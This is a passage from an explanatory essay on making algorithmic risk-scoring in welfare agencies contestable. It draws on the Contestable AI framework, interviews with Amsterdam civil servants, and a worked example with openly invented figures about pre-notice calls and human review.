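Both texts are mainly about the official. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) is about what would let people dispute a system at any stage, including during development. Its framework of five system features and six development practices is based on 19 academic papers. The examples from Marta's agency are invented.

| Element | What it could mean at Marta's agency |
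|---|---|
| **Features** | |
| Built-in safeguards against harmful behaviour | A second system, run by an outside body, checks each hold and sends disagreements to a person |
| Interactive control over decisions | The caseworker can correct a wage date or add context before the software recalculates the score |
| Explanations of system behaviour | Marta learns how the hold came about and why the agency thinks it is right |
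| Human review and intervention requests | Marta or her adviser can put arguments to a reviewer who is able to change the result |
| Tools for scrutiny | Outsiders can read how the contractor built the model and how well it performs |
| **Practices** | |
| Safeguards before development | The agency assesses likely harm, and settles who can contest what, before it orders a model |
| Agonistic development | Claimants and their representatives argue with developers over what should count as a sign of risk |
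| Quality assurance during development | Developers test the model with claimants and caseworkers, and have time to change it |
| Quality assurance after deployment | Staff monitor results and treat objections as information about faults |
| Risk mitigation | Staff and claimants learn what the model can and cannot do |
| Third-party oversight | A regulator or charity can inspect the system, in confidence if necessary |

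"Agonistic" here means that developers expect conflict and use it to improve the system. People must agree on how to settle disagreements, but not on every design choice. Alfrink and colleagues admit that an agency could use such procedures to excuse careless design, so they say the agency must also account for the decisions that led to the dispute.

Under the framework, one well-placed official is not enough. If Marta and the reviewer never exchange arguments, having him at the end of the process does not make the decision contestable in the framework's sense. The researchers leave open how many people an agency needs and which tasks one person can combine. They also say that many of the papers did not rest on tested interventions and that their framework still needed validation.

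### What Amsterdam's civil servants said

For *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), Alfrink, Keller and colleagues discussed the idea with 17 Amsterdam civil servants who worked with AI and would have to carry it out. The researchers interviewed them between May and September 2022 and showed them a two-minute film they had made about an imagined car that photographs rubbish in the street so that the city can plan its collections. In the film, residents feel watched, the system mistakes people's belongings for rubbish, and its predictions go out of date. Residents complain and discuss the problem with a city representative, and the city improves the system.

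The civil servants were broadly sympathetic, but their answers yielded 13 obstacles. One said the film assumed "a very assertive citizen" and a city representative with the time and willingness to listen. Several thought a face-to-face conversation in every case would often be too much work. Another compared the likely workload with that of freedom of information requests, where staff were two years behind.

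Knowledge of the systems was also scarce. People inside the city had described one model's score of 0.8 as 80% accuracy, but it measured how closely the areas the model marked in an image overlapped with the correct ones. The departments that used a system were supposed to explain it but did not always do so. Residents' emailed questions sometimes went to development teams, who answered them although this was not their job.

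In the camera-car system that Amsterdam actually uses to enforce parking rules, the human in the loop is better equipped. If the system finds no payment or permit, an inspector examines four photographs to see whether, for example, the driver was unloading. An inspector who is unsure can send a colleague on a scooter to look. Inspectors therefore have evidence beyond the register and a way to follow up on doubts. Even so, Alfrink and colleagues conclude that the city kept humans in its enforcement systems more to comply with the law than to control quality.

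Ten of the 17 interviewees worked in innovation and research, and none worked in the benefits department. The interviews are so better evidence of the obstacles inside a large city government than of what benefits caseworkers think.

### From the first doubt to the upheld objection

For Marta, the best time to explain her wages is before the hold. One of the holiday landlords proposed a conversation at that point, and the Robodebt reassessments suggest it could help, but no study discussed here measures how many mistakes a call prevents. Amsterdam's legal department calls people only after they have begun an appeal. Staff listen, look for another solution and offer them the chance to withdraw. By then the first harm has been done, and a busy agency could use the call to talk people out of their appeals.

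Calls also have drawbacks. The Dutch authority warns that people may dislike being asked for more information, and that further investigation can itself affect them significantly. The caseworker should therefore ask Marta about the one doubtful fact rather than demand a year's bank statements.

If he still has doubts after the call, the letter should begin with a justification. It could say: "Your record shows no wages in April and two payments in May. We need to know whether you reported your April income correctly. A payslip would settle this." The model's weights can go on a later page for anyone who wants them. The landlords' interviews support this order, and Alfrink and colleagues also conclude that people need a justification as well as an explanation.

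Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, explain why counterfactual explanations are a poor substitute, a doubt Karusala and colleagues share. Such an explanation can offer what Huang and Grote call recourse, by helping Marta plan for the next decision, but contesting means getting a past decision revoked. They argue that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in the data. For instance, an explanation might show that a longer tenancy would have lowered her score without mentioning the wage date.

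One proposal is to let people try a limited number of changes on the model. Marta could move one payment back to April and see whether the score falls below 70. If it did, she could show the reviewer the result. But she would only think to try this if she already suspected the date was wrong, so the agency should still show her the wage record.

The reviewer should not have handled the case before. In the Dutch city that used Avola, complaints went back to the caseworker responsible, who had his own decision to defend. A separate reviewer avoids this, but the score can still sway him because, as the Dutch authority notes, people tend to fix on whatever they see first. He could read Marta's letter and payslip and write down a provisional view before opening the score. The case for a separate reviewer rests mainly on reasoning about incentives. A reviewer can also make results worse, so the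 agency should compare his accuracy with the model's.

Independent helpers need funding that the agency cannot easily withdraw. Research on accompaniment describes what helpers do for people but not how often their help succeeds. Another reason to fund them is that wealthier people may object more often and get better results. In the camera-car interviews, Amsterdam staff described a similar problem, which they called "reporting inequality". Wealthier neighbourhoods reported more stray rubbish and got better service than staff considered fair. Simple disputes may need only simple help, such as the Dutch service that objects to parking fines on people's behalf free of charge. Marta's adviser may need several hours, and his funding should come from a department whose decisions he does not challenge.

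The agency's internal record of each decision should show what the caseworker checked, whether or not he agreed with the model. The Dutch authority wants assessors to be able to justify accepting an output as well as rejecting it. Software could log which documents he opened, and he could add a line such as "rang bakery, April wages paid late". A record with no checks is a better reason to question him than his agreement with the score.

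When Marta's objection succeeds, the agency learns something about its system but may not pass the information on. The camera-car interviewees said city staff could report system faults through an internal channel that residents could not use directly. Amsterdam also had no way to retrain its machine-learning models on residents' feedback. Alfrink and colleagues propose that agencies monitor all appeals together and send the patterns they find to both developers and policymakers.

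Retraining a model directly on upheld objections could make reporting inequality worse, because the model would learn most from the people who are best at complaining. It would be fairer to look for everyone with the same problem. After Marta's case, the agency could search for claims with no wages in one month and two payments in the next, and check them all, including those of people who never objected. The contract with the supplier must also allow for corrections. Amsterdam's contracts typically ran for three years, and the city sometimes had to wait for a new tender before it could demand a change.

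A collective complaint would let the forty claimants raise the fault together. The literature that Alfrink and colleagues reviewed suggests publishing appeal cases so that people can compare their treatment. An agency would have to do this without identifying anyone. Support for these measures is mostly theoretical, although group action by the students and Medicaid recipients described earlier did affect the system itself. One Amsterdam official said of ten similar complaints, "There might be something wrong so let us look at that." An agency could require the overseer to investigate when similar complaints accumulate, and suspend similar holds in the meantime.

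### What a call before every notice costs

The call probably takes the most staff time of these measures. This section's example shows how it could still be worthwhile. The example and all its figures, including those in the table, are invented.

A model flags 1,000 claims, 300 of them wrongly. If the agency sends every notice without a call, 25% of the wrongly flagged people object, as do 10% of the other 700. That makes 75 + 70 = 145 objections, which take 290 hours to review at two hours each. Reviewers correct 80% of the 75 errors they see, or 60. Of the 240 errors that remain, 225 go uncorrected because the people affected never object.

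Now suppose an official spends 20 minutes on a call before each notice, and the calls also catch 80% of the errors. The calls take about 333 hours and stop 240 wrong notices. Of the 60 people who still receive a wrong notice, 15 object, as do the same 70 others. Reviewing these 85 objections takes 170 hours and corrects 12 errors. Together, the calls and reviews take about 503 hours and leave 48 errors.

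| Arrangement | Hours on calls | Hours on reviews | Total hours | Wrong notices sent | Errors left |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Review only | 0 | 290 | 290 | 300 | 240 |
| Calls catch 80% of errors | 333 | 170 | 503 | 60 | 48 |
| Calls catch 40% | 333 | 230 | 563 | 180 | 144 |
| Calls catch 20% | 333 | 260 | 593 | 240 | 192 |

With effective calls, the agency spends 213 extra hours to remove 192 more errors, a little over an hour per error. The benefit to claimants is larger than the last column shows, because 60 honest people receive a wrong notice instead of 300. Under review alone, even those who win their objection may go weeks without rent money.

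The result depends heavily on how many errors the calls catch, and 80% is optimistic. Allegheny County's hotline workers overrode fewer than half of the mandatory labels that a fault had produced. If the calls catch only 20% of the errors, each additional correction takes more than six hours of staff time, and the agency might do better to fund advisers. If advisers raised the share of wrongly flagged people who object from 25% to 75%, reviews would take 590 hours and leave 120 errors. Calls that catch 20% would take about as many staff hours and leave 72 more errors. However, the 590 hours exclude the advisers' time, and all 300 wrongly flagged people would still receive a wrong notice.

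Calls can fail because claimants don't answer unknown numbers or distrust the caller. An official who reads from a script and asks Marta whether she has "anything to add" will also learn less than one who asks her which month a payment was for.

The example also assumes that reviewers do as well after the calls as before, though the remaining errors may be the hardest to spot. Even if reviewers corrected only 40% of the errors in the later objections, 54 would remain instead of 48. A more serious risk is that callers wrongly drop some of the 700 correct flags. If persuasive stories led them to drop 5%, the agency would miss 35 cases. It can estimate both kinds of mistake in a trial by calling a random half of those flagged and independently checking a sample from each half.

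### When an agency cannot fill the posts

At the same rates, an agency with only 290 hours can properly handle the calls and reviews for about 576 flags. Rather than make bad calls or none, it could raise the threshold until the model produces no more flags than that, so that the number of people under suspicion depends on how many the agency can treat fairly.

If even a small number of flags is too many for the available staff, the agency should not deploy the model. In some cases the law supports this. According to Tweede Kamer (2025), a document from the Dutch lower house, the Dutch Data Protection Authority advised in October 2024 on automated risk selection by the tax administration, the benefits office and customs. These agencies may select cases this way without a specific legal basis if the selection is used only to decide whether to take steps such as asking questions or collecting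 information. Any consequences must wait until a person has meaningfully handled the case. The authority also requires the agencies to investigate and address the risk of discrimination, and to check for it periodically afterwards. An agency that relies on this advice but has nobody to handle the cases is no longer permitted to select them this way.

Reasons other than staffing can also justify a refusal. The Dutch authority warns that detailed questions about human intervention can hide a larger problem, such as a decision that is unethical in itself. Some respondents to its consultation asked whether an algorithm was suitable at all.

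An agency that decides not to deploy a model keeps the faults of its existing process, as Amsterdam did when it ended Smart Check. The agency should compare that process with the model as it will actually be staffed. A business case that counts the hours saved on first decisions but leaves out calls, reviews and advisers makes the model look better than it is.

Agencies also lose staff after a system is running. Marta's agency can prepare for this by continuing payments until an official has made the call and confirmed the hold. If officials fall behind on calls, the agency may overpay some claimants for a few weeks, but Marta can still pay her rent.
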